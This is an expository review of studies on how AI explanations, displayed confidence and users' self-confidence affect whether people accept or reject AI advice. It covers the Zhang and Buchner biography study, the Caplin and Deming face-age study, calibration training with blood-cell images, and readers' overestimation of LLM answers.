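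An explanation can improve users' accuracy without helping them judge the AI. If the AI is much more accurate than they are, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores. Fok and Weld note that in many of the studies where explanations helped people, the AI was far more accurate than they were, and no team did better than the AI working alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from blind trust in the AI rather than better judgment.

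### When a hard decision has no clear answer

The hard mazes took effort, but each had one exit that anyone could confirm. Many other decisions are hard because several answers are plausible, and more effort doesn't settle them. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help with such decisions.

The 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction. The highlights came from LIME, the method used in the review experiment.

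The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. It ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the same answer, to 0.66, where 47% did. A biography counts as easy if one answer seems obvious, even if that answer is wrong.

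The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. The researchers had excluded biographies on which most people in a small pre-study made the same mistake as the AI, so that agreement with the AI would be a better sign of its influence. Each participant judged five of the 14 with the AI's help, along with 14 that the AI had classified correctly.

Highlights reduced agreement with wrong predictions on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = .039). The regression coefficients imply that, at difficulty *d*, the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were 2.99 × 0.11^*d* times as high without highlights as with them. This ratio is about 2.4 for the easiest biography and falls to 1 at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people would choose the same answer unaided. For the hardest biography it is 0.7, so highlights made people more likely to accept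 the mistake.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues think people could use the highlights to verify the AI's answer only if they already knew the answer. For example, someone who can see that a biography describes a surgeon will notice that the AI gave too much weight to the word "university", but someone who can't decide between professor and physician may take the same highlight as a good reason to choose professor.

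This is consistent with the maze results, because difficulty means something different in each study. Someone lost in a large maze still knows that paths can't go through walls, while someone unsure about a biography has no such rule. Explanations help when users know a rule that wrong answers visibly break and can apply it with less effort than deciding unaided.

Highlights helped even with easy biographies, which is hard to explain by effort alone. People can classify these biographies at a glance, so highlights should save them little effort, and the drawn path didn't clearly help in small mazes. But the AI's wrong predictions still misled some people on easy biographies. They may have skimmed the text once they had an answer, and the highlights may have led them to look at it again.

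The biography results aren't strong. There were only 14 biographies, and their difficulty scores clustered between 0.4 and 0.5, so few were very easy or very hard. When the biographies were divided into three difficulty groups, the AI's effect on agreement with the wrong answer, compared with no AI, didn't differ significantly between people with and without highlights in any group. The effect on accuracy showed a similar pattern, but the interaction with difficulty wasn't significant (p = .118).

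An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which Zhang, Buchner and colleagues cite, supports this. Explanations of how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction helped people rely on the AI appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about. If this pattern holds generally, highlighting is least effective on the tasks where people most need help. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues suggest using it to supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation, where a reviewer must spot occasional mistakes. They recommend other help for difficult decisions such as diagnosis, for example references to the medical literature.

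### Reasons as a sign of competence

An explanation can increase trust even if it contains no information. In an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019), which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. The idea goes back to research from 1978, which found that people comply with requests more often when they hear a reason, even if it adds nothing, as in asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies".

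*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) provided some of the best-known evidence that AI explanations can have a similar effect. It used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but those who also saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations made people follow more of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. Even explanations written by humans had this effect.

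If a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes/no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements. An explanation that leads the person to accept the AI's answer more often, regardless of who is right, will then correct as many of the person's answers as it makes wrong. Over-reliance rises and under-reliance falls, but accuracy stays the same, so the explanation would appear to have no effect in a study that reported only accuracy.

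Vasconcelos and colleagues offer another reading of these results, based on effort. Judging the sentiment of a review may have been so easy that explanations saved no work, while explanations of the logic questions may have taken as long to follow as the questions took to answer. In both cases, people would have had little reason to use the explanations to check the AI. This could explain why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, but not why they increased agreement with wrong predictions, since for that to happen people must have found something in the explanations persuasive.

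Some researchers test explanations with a "proxy task": they ask people to predict what the AI will do, to see whether they understand it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that good results on such a task didn't predict good results when people made the decisions themselves with the AI's help.

In the loan example, an officer who has to predict the AI's decision benefits from knowing that it gives a lot of weight to credit history. When she has to decide whether to lend, knowing this still helps her predict the AI's recommendation, but not judge whether it is right. If the AI is 80% accurate, she could predict all of its decisions, follow them, and still be wrong about 20% of the applicants. The explanation was also built to reveal the answer to the proxy task, but it may leave out facts about the applicant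 that matter to the real decision.

The other half of the title refers to questions about trust and preference. A user may like an explanation because it makes the AI seem capable, so a designer who asks users which explanation they prefer could end up choosing the most persuasive one.

### Explanations, trust and responsibility in car pricing

The usual account is that explanations fail because people ignore them or can't follow them. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose that explanations may also do harm when people process them as intended. Someone who finds the AI's reasoning clear may conclude that the AI is good at the task, and may also feel that it shares responsibility for the outcome. Both beliefs could make the person less careful.

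In one experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time during the experiment.

On average, people changed about one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. The advice therefore made their answers less accurate overall, which can happen when an AI is no more accurate than a coin toss.

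After the twelve decisions, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible it was for the results. People who found it more transparent also rated it more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings for competence and responsibility were each associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches. In the researchers' model, the paths from transparency through competence and responsibility add up to 0.428 and the direct path is −0.255, so the overall association between transparency and these switches is 0.173.

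Perceived transparency had almost the same overall association (0.174) with switches from wrong to right answers. People who thought they could see how the AI worked changed their answers more often but were no better at judging when to change them. This is what one would expect if people took the explanations as a sign that the AI was competent.

The evidence that the explanations caused harmful switches is weak. They raised perceived transparency by only 0.192 in the model. Multiplying this by 0.173 gives an effect on harmful switches of about 0.03, and the simple correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switches was only 0.105. Most of the pattern comes from differences between people's impressions of the AI, which the study didn't control. People also rated the AI after making their decisions, so those who had often followed it may have called it competent and responsible to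 justify their choices.

Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how carefully people thought about the explanations. Their results therefore can't show that the harm came from people who thought about the explanations carefully. The idea about responsibility deserves a direct test that varies who is answerable for the decision.

### Feeling that one understands

People can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. They tend to believe they understand things much more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to draw one.

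In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied what people infer from entirely accurate explanations. Their 200 participants saw four kinds: a description of the model's structure, a picture of the boundary between its possible decisions, a counterfactual, and a ranking of features by importance. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left open, and rated their confidence in each judgment.

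Readers can easily overinterpret a counterfactual in this way. A loan officer who learns that the AI would have approved an applicant for a loan of 110,000 may infer that loan size mattered most. But credit history may have mattered much more, even if no small change in it would have reversed the decision.

Participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation showed than what it left open. They understood feature rankings and pictures of the decision boundary more easily than counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the rankings and pictures.

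Confidence was a reliable sign of understanding only for information that the explanations contained. People who understood this information correctly were more confident than those who didn't. But people who misread what the explanations left open were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits. An organisation that followed its most confident employee would therefore get good answers only about what an explanation showed.

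The explanations described simple models whose workings are fully visible, so people's mistakes can't have come from inaccurate explanations. Better methods for producing accurate explanations wouldn't prevent these mistakes.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who read explanations that broke individual predictions down into contributions from each input. Xuan and colleagues report that these people drew conclusions about how the model worked in general. For example, a long bar beside credit history for one applicant could lead a loan officer to believe that credit history always matters most. She might then feel that she knew when to trust the AI, even though it doesn't follow that rule.

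Neither finding shows that people who misunderstand an explanation then make worse decisions. Xuan and colleagues tested what people believed about a model but did not ask them to accept or reject its advice. Separately, Fok and Weld cite four studies in which explanations made the AI seem more useful or made people more confident in their decisions, but they caution that neither effect necessarily improves performance.

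### Explanations that made people reject good advice

Greater certainty can also make people follow the AI less. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, asked people to run a bread shop, ordering loaves each day before knowing how many customers would come. In each of 30 rounds, most participants chose a quantity, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided which of the two to use.

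Following the AI was almost always the better policy. Its orders were within about 3% of the best possible quantity by the end, and only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than it did. Even so, people used its suggestions less than half the time. The groups differed in what they learned about the model:

| Information about the model | Suggestions followed, all participants | Steady demand | Variable demand |
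|---|---|---|---|
| General information about AI only | 45.2% | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 46.5% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates each order | 39.9% | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

People who learned both how the AI calculated orders and the reasoning behind its recommendations followed it significantly less than people who had no explanation of the model (p = .015). The difference was less certain for those who learned only how it calculated orders (p = .074), and learning only the reasoning made almost no difference.

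Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation led to computational overconfidence, meaning that people thought they could work out a better order themselves. This fits the idea that people become more certain of their own decisions when they feel they understand something. But people would behave the same way if the method simply looked unimpressive. The algorithm adjusts its orders according to past sales, and some people may have expected something cleverer from an AI.

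People also had less reason to follow the advice when demand was steady, because always following it would have raised their earnings by only about 3%, compared with 27% when demand varied widely. Some people with steady demand may have sensibly decided that their own orders were good enough.

Still, explanations don't always increase agreement. In the bread shop study, adding a detailed explanation to a good model led people to use it less. In the loan study, counterfactuals seemed to help people reject wrong predictions, though the evidence was thin.

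### Can explanations keep trust in line with accuracy?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, that attempts to explain opaque models to users have failed and that reforming them may only add to the confusion. They limit this claim to explanations that developers add to complex models afterwards to build or calibrate trust, and they accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

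Part of their argument is that explanations of this kind, which come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of how important each input was, are either unnecessary or possibly unfaithful. If the second model matched the original exactly, people could understand the original directly. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful, or at least nobody knows how faithful it is.

The mazes show that this isn't enough to rule out calibration. Users didn't need to know whether the AI had really found its exit by following the drawn path, because a path that avoided every wall proved that the exit was right. No AI had, since the researchers generated both the answers and the paths. Fok and Weld accordingly regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. The findings of Xuan and colleagues also support this view, because people drew false conclusions from explanations that were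 faithful.

But the maze results give little reason to trust the explanations that Afroogh and colleagues criticise. Vasconcelos and colleagues used explanations that always exposed the AI's mistakes, in a task with one clear answer, and they caution that SHAP and similar methods don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is true. For loans, medical risks and other uncertain outcomes, nobody has an equivalent of the maze wall that would let users see when the AI is wrong. The best evidence that ordinary highlighting can reduce over-reliance comes from the easy biographies, where the model was simple and most people could have answered without it.

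Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without requiring the system to provide explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and likewise wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such tests can correct a false belief about a model's overall accuracy, but a loan officer can't use them to check whether the model is right about a particular applicant.

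## How users' confidence in themselves decides what they accept

When a loan officer disagrees with the AI and can't check its prediction, she has to weigh how sure she is against how reliable the AI is. If she overrates her own judgment, she will reject good advice. When she and the AI agree, she may become so sure of the shared answer that she stops looking for mistakes. The first kind of overconfidence arises before the advice and the second after it, and they need different remedies.

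### The arithmetic of disagreement and agreement

Suppose the officer is 70% sure that "accept" is right, and an AI that is right 80% of the time says "reject". If the AI is equally accurate for good and bad applicants and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she can combine the two judgments by adding their log-odds. The AI's term is negative here because it points the other way:

ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) − ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54

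The sum of −0.54 converts back to a probability of 37%, so "accept" is now more likely wrong than right, and she should switch. If she claims to be 90% sure, the sum becomes 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, or 69%, and she keeps her answer. When the AI agrees with her, its term is positive.

| Officer's confidence in "accept" | Chance that "accept" is right if the AI says "reject" | Chance that "accept" is right if the AI says "accept" |
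|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 90% |
| 90% | 69% | 97% |

If she is really right 70% of the time, the upper row gives the correct probabilities, however confident she claims to be. Her inflated confidence leads her to keep her own answer when it has a 37% chance of being right, and to be 97% sure of a shared answer that has a 90% chance.

As with the radiologists, even 90% is too high if both judgments rest on the same evidence. If she misjudges every application that the AI misjudges, both are right on 70 of 100 applications and both are wrong on 20. When they agree, they are then right in 70 of 90 cases, or 78%, slightly less than the AI's own 80%.

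This second error leads the officer to skip a worthwhile check. Suppose a call to the applicant's employer would reveal any mistake, the call costs 50 in staff time, and a wrong decision costs 1,000. The call is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. An officer who is 97% sure puts that chance at 3% and won't call, although the real chance is between 10% and 22%.

Feedback on an officer's unaided decisions could correct the overconfidence that makes her reject good advice from the AI. Reminding her that the AI makes mistakes would make her reject more good advice. If she and the AI agree and she is too sure of their answer, she needs evidence that neither has used, such as the phone call. Telling her that she is less accurate than she thinks would make her somewhat less sure of that answer, but it would also make her give way to the AI more often when they disagreed.

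Overconfidence before seeing the AI's advice harms a decision only when the user's confidence exceeds the AI's accuracy. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 78% of the time. She should still switch when an AI that is 80% accurate disagrees with her, and she will, because she still rates herself below the AI. Underconfidence can also do harm, by making a user defer to an AI that is less accurate than she is. If the evidence in a case makes the officer right 90% of the time but she puts her accuracy at only 70%, she will switch to the AI's answer when she should have kept her own.

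### One puzzle in three stages

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of 27 master's students in science and engineering before and after they received AI advice. The students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

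Each student worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles. In one block, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and a written explanation. In the other, the answers came from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, with a heatmap showing which parts of the images had affected its output. The interface showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, a rough average of the two models.

| | Before the AI | After the prediction | After the explanation |
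|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction made the students more accurate but not more confident. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = .010), which did not improve their accuracy (p = .960). This is overconfidence after the advice, though confidence rose by only a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Some of the increase may have come from considering the same answer again, because the explanation always came last and no group took a third look at the puzzle without one.

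The students' confidence before the advice strongly predicted whether they took it. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they adopted its answer in 81.8% of cases if their confidence had been 1, and in 35.9% if it had been 5. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). A student who would have adopted half of the conflicting answers would adopt about 37% of them with one more point of confidence.

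The estimate controls for whether the student's first answer was right and whether the AI was right. Confident students therefore resisted the AI more even when their answers were no better. The analysis was exploratory, and Cohen and colleagues caution that resisting advice isn't the same as judging it well.

It is unfair to compare the students' final accuracy of 49% with that of the AI, which was described as 76% accurate. Each block ended once the student and the AI had disagreed four times, so the puzzles on which they disagreed weigh heavily in the results. The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements they analysed, or 52%. The students were right in 103 of them after seeing the AI's answers, and in 100 after seeing its explanations. They would have done slightly better by always adopting the AI's answer than they did by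 choosing when to follow it.

### Which kind of help worked

Cohen and colleagues then ran two experiments comparing ways of supporting the user. For each experiment, they chose ten hard questions so that the AI was right on six. In both experiments, 20 people saw each version.

| Support | Puzzles: final accuracy | Puzzles: AI mistakes corrected | Logic questions: final accuracy | Logic questions: AI mistakes corrected |
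|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | – | – | – |
| Prediction plus AI-written explanation | not significantly different from the other AI versions | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Prediction plus probability of each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction plus expert-written explanation | – | – | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Prediction only | not significantly different from the other AI versions | – | 48.5% | 27.5% |

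On the puzzles, accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in all four versions with AI, including one with a heatmap. The versions didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how many of the AI's mistakes people corrected (p = .055 for corrections). The groups also saw partly different puzzles, because the researchers needed six right and four wrong answers from each model. A group's result could therefore reflect its puzzles as much as its display.

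ChatGPT-5 answered the logic questions, which came from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Its written explanations helped people on these questions. Those who saw them followed 89.2% of its right answers, corrected almost half of its wrong ones, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The prompt had asked the model to comment on every answer option, and those comments may have given readers reasons to choose a different option. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one of them may be a copying error, but the difference in accuracy is large.

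Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best support depends on the task. They suggest that explanations in words suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns, though the experiments also differed in model and in the quality of the explanations and probabilities. On the logic questions, for example, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities would have done little to warn users about errors.

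The researchers also calculated that a simple division of labour would have scored 69.5% on the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the same people deciding everything themselves. The rule took the AI's answer when its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next, and otherwise kept the answer of the person who had seen those probabilities. The user's self-confidence doesn't affect the cases that the AI settles, but in those cases the AI's wrong answers are accepted too. The rule wasn't tested with a separate group.

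### People who overrate their performance

If confident people resist advice, people who overrate themselves probably resist it too much. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this with 249 people and the same kind of logic questions. Participants answered six questions in two steps, with advice from an AI that was right on four, and then estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
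|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju attribute the low scores in the last column to an illusion of competence. They connect it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. On this account, people who think they are good at logic reject advice that would have helped them because they see little reason to defer.

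The table would look much the same if rejecting advice caused the overestimation, rather than the reverse. Suppose everyone expects to get four of the six questions right, whatever they do. Those who reject good advice will score two or three and count as overestimating. Those who accept it and also catch a mistake will score five and count as underestimating. This can happen because the researchers used the same answers to sort people into groups and to compare the groups. Juslin and colleagues criticised studies of the hard-easy effect for using accuracy twice, which creates the same problem.

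The estimates also concerned answers given with the AI's help, so they don't measure how good people thought they were at logic before seeing any advice. That earlier belief supposedly made them reject the advice. People can overrate their assisted work and still accept a lot of help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), for example, AI raised people's LSAT scores but also led them to overestimate their performance.

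He and colleagues then gave about half of the participants a four-question tutorial that showed the right answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 in a second set of six questions. The accuracy of those who had overestimated their score rose from 46% to 51%, which wasn't a significant change. The accuracy of those who had underestimated it fell from 73% to 55%.

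The researchers suggest that the tutorial taught this last group that they were better than they had thought, which made them feel superior to the AI. If so, correcting underconfidence did harm, and a training programme should treat the two groups differently. But these tests compared people only with their own earlier results, and people with unusually high or low first scores tend to score closer to the average the second time, even without a tutorial. When the researchers compared the second set of answers between people with and without the tutorial, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

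### Ability, and knowing one's ability

To separate people's skill from their self-knowledge, researchers need to measure both without AI help. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) had 732 people look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person pictured was over 21. About two-thirds of participants saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The researchers used the other photographs to measure each participant's accuracy alone and how well their confidence matched it.

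When working alone, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. The hard-easy effect may account for part of this, because the researchers deliberately chose faces whose ages were hard to judge (16 to 19 or 23 to 26).

The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people who worked without it. Participants knew that it was more accurate than the average person and that its probabilities were well calibrated. Seeing its estimates raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from about 65.5%, but 68% of them did worse than if they had always copied the AI.

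How much someone gained depended on both skill and self-knowledge. The regression coefficients imply these gains for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each:

| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate alone | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| More accurate alone | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

Less accurate people gained more from the AI because they had more room to improve with its help. Among equally skilled people, those who knew how good they were gained more than those who didn't. Without the AI, calibration made no detectable difference to accuracy. Knowing that they judge age poorly helps people decide when to defer to a better judge, though it doesn't improve their own judgment.

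As the log-odds example predicts, more confident people erred mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people mainly on those where it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues measured self-confidence on photographs without AI, so rejecting advice could not have produced the overconfidence.

They also estimated how the results would change if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The AI alone narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. With perfect calibration, the gap would have narrowed to 2.3, because the least accurate people were also among the worst at judging their own accuracy and so missed much of the AI's help.

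This projection assumes that people who learned to be calibrated would use the AI as well as those who already were. The researchers assigned the AI at random but couldn't randomly assign how well people knew their own limits. People who know their limits may also be more attentive or more open to advice, and either trait could explain why they used the AI better. Controlling for scores on a short intelligence test hardly changed the result, which rules out intelligence as the explanation but not these other traits.

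### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistakes

Most of these participants were overconfident, but a bad AI can also lower people's confidence in themselves. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked how good and bad experiences changed people's confidence in an AI and in themselves. They concluded that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, guided their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions.

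Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures. When someone accepts a bad suggestion and learns that the decision was wrong, they lose confidence in their own judgment. They are then more inclined to accept the AI's next suggestion, which leads to more mistakes and even less self-confidence. The researchers call this a vicious cycle, and it could keep people using a poor AI long after its record gave them good reason to stop.

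Feedback on the final decision alone makes this confusion more likely because it doesn't show whether the person or the AI made the mistake. A loan officer who hears that 10 of her last 40 decisions were wrong can't tell whether she should have trusted herself more or less. If she also sees her own first answers and the AI's, she can count how often each was right when they disagreed. Without this detail, feedback meant to correct overconfidence may produce underconfidence instead.

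Users' confidence in the AI probably does have some effect outside that experiment. In several of the studies on displayed confidence, people switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI showed high confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites related research on reminders and study notes, in which people weighed their confidence in the aid against their confidence in themselves. The log-odds sum also includes a term for each, and if the AI's term barely changes from case to case, users' confidence in themselves will account for most of the differences in what they accept.

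### Self-confidence drifts towards the AI's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that the AI's confidence influences the user's. Their 270 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, in three stages of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they answered first and then saw the prediction and confidence of an AI that was right 80% of the time and whose confidence averaged 80.4%.

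During the second stage, participants' average confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's 80.4%, and it stayed closer in the third stage, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy didn't change. They were right about 64% of the time without help, so most were already overconfident, and moving up towards 80% made them more so. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident.

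Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so lowering their confidence towards the AI's improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI. Raising their confidence helped them too, at least until it exceeded their accuracy.

Some participants received the AI's advice and made the final decision. For a second group, the computer chose whichever answer had the higher stated confidence. A third group only watched the AI decide. The drift toward the AI's confidence didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so people may pick up an AI's level of certainty without relying on its advice at all. Li and colleagues think people imitate it, much as people who make decisions together come to express similar confidence.

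Learning the right answer after each case weakened the effect. Participants who got this feedback still moved towards the AI's confidence while it was present, but by the third stage they weren't significantly closer to it than at the start, whereas those without feedback stayed close.

The experiment had no group that completed all 120 cases without an AI. Most people's confidence started below 80%, so anything else that raised it, such as growing familiarity with the task, would also have moved it closer to the AI's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other influences on confidence could have had this effect. They note that some people's confidence fell towards the AI's, but a few unusually high averages would probably have fallen on a second measurement anyway.

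The participants who made the final decisions also rated their confidence in them. On average, this confidence was within 3.0 points of the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. The closer match may be reasonable, since about 88% of their final answers were the same as the AI's and the AI was right 80% of the time, which makes 80% a fair level of confidence. It is a mistake to be as confident in one's own unaided answers, for which about 64% confidence is appropriate.

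The confidence people take from an AI after one decision can therefore make them overconfident before the next. Among participants with an advisory AI, those whose self-confidence was worse calibrated followed fewer of its wrong predictions but rejected more of its right ones, and their final accuracy was somewhat lower (r = −0.22). A confident AI could thus make people too sure of themselves to take its advice. But these are only correlations between people, and the same pattern could arise if the worse-calibrated participants were less capable or more stubborn.

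The drift is a more direct problem for the rule that picks the more confident answer. If a person who is right 64% of the time learns to report the same 80% confidence as the AI, the rule has no basis for choosing between their answers. Worse calibration was correlated with lower accuracy in this group (r = −0.43).

### An AI that understates its certainty

If people absorb an AI's level of certainty, an AI that sounds less certain might correct their overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a test of this with 300 novices. They judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each. They took the final test without the AI or feedback.

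All participants saw predictions from the same neural network and knew it was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because the network had learned from human probability judgments. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over four-fifths of the images. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

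Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual share of blasts shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, while the other groups' gaps hardly changed. The advantage over each of the other groups was statistically credible.

The researchers describe the change with a formula like the one for displayed confidence in *Learning to Trust*. Leaving out a small general bias, it is

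log-odds that the cell is a blast = *α* × log-odds of the stated probability

A perfectly calibrated person has an *α* of 1, and a lower value means that their probabilities are too extreme. The cautious group's average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 after the training. At 0.29, a cell that someone calls 90% likely to be a blast is actually a blast about 65% of the time. At 0.55, the figure is 77%, so the group was still overconfident, but much less so.

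People who used the cautious AI became less sure in general, but they didn't learn which cells deserved more certainty. Their resolution improved slightly, but not credibly more than in the other groups, and accuracy rose by about three points in all three groups. A further analysis corrected for each group's general tendency to be too extreme and found only slight gains in the information left in its judgments. These gains were no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only predictions.

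That limits how much the training could help someone decide whether to take advice. A loan officer who lowers all of her confidence ratings will accept more of the AI's suggestions, including some she was right to reject. To know which suggestions to accept, she would need to know which of her own answers are doubtful. The experiment didn't test how people used advice afterwards, since the AI was absent from the final part. It also covered only one session and one task, so the improvement may fade or fail to carry over to other decisions.

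The very certain display didn't make calibration worse, even though a drift towards the AI's confidence might have that effect. Almost half of the participants' judgments were at most 10% or at least 90% before they saw any predictions, so the judgments may have had little room to become more extreme.

A display that understates the AI's confidence may suit a learner but not someone who is deciding with the AI's help. In the city-photo experiment, people rejected more good advice when the AI understated its confidence. The paper therefore treats the probability that describes the model and the signal that teaches the user as two separate design tasks. It warns against secretly misreporting the model's uncertainty, and recommends keeping the accurate figure available and telling users when and why a training display differs from it. The right adjustment would also depend on the learner. An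 AI that understates its confidence gives an overconfident person a useful example, but it could lower an underconfident person's confidence even further below what their accuracy warrants.

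## When prediction, confidence and explanation arrive as one written answer

A loan officer who asks a chatbot about an applicant might read: "I would decline this application. The credit history is poor, and the loan is large for someone with this income." The answer contains a prediction and reasons but no percentage for confidence, so she has to judge how certain the model is from the tone, and a plain "I would decline" sounds certain.

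The officer can compare the answer with the application form, but someone who asks about physics or case law often has nothing similar to check it against, because the question is one line long and the evidence is in books they haven't read. The answer is then both the advice and the main evidence for it. An explanation can lead people to accept an answer by helping them check it, by making the AI seem competent, or by making them feel they understand. Checking becomes the hardest of the three, while the other two need only fluent text.

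### What the model's score shows and its text leaves out

Language models produce something like a confidence score, because they calculate a probability for each possible next word. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these scores with the confidence of people who saw only the text. For multiple-choice questions, they used the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "true".

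In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered the trivia questions.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on the selected questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |
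| Model's accuracy before selection | 63% | 51% | 85% |
| Calibration error of the model's score | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error of readers' confidence | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Separation of right from wrong by the model's score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Separation of right from wrong by readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Separation, a measure of resolution, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

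Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. The extent of this overestimation depends on the models' error rates, which the researchers' choice of questions raised. To cover every level of model confidence, they included unusually many questions on which the model was unsure. This lowered the model's accuracy on the trivia questions from 85% to 63%.

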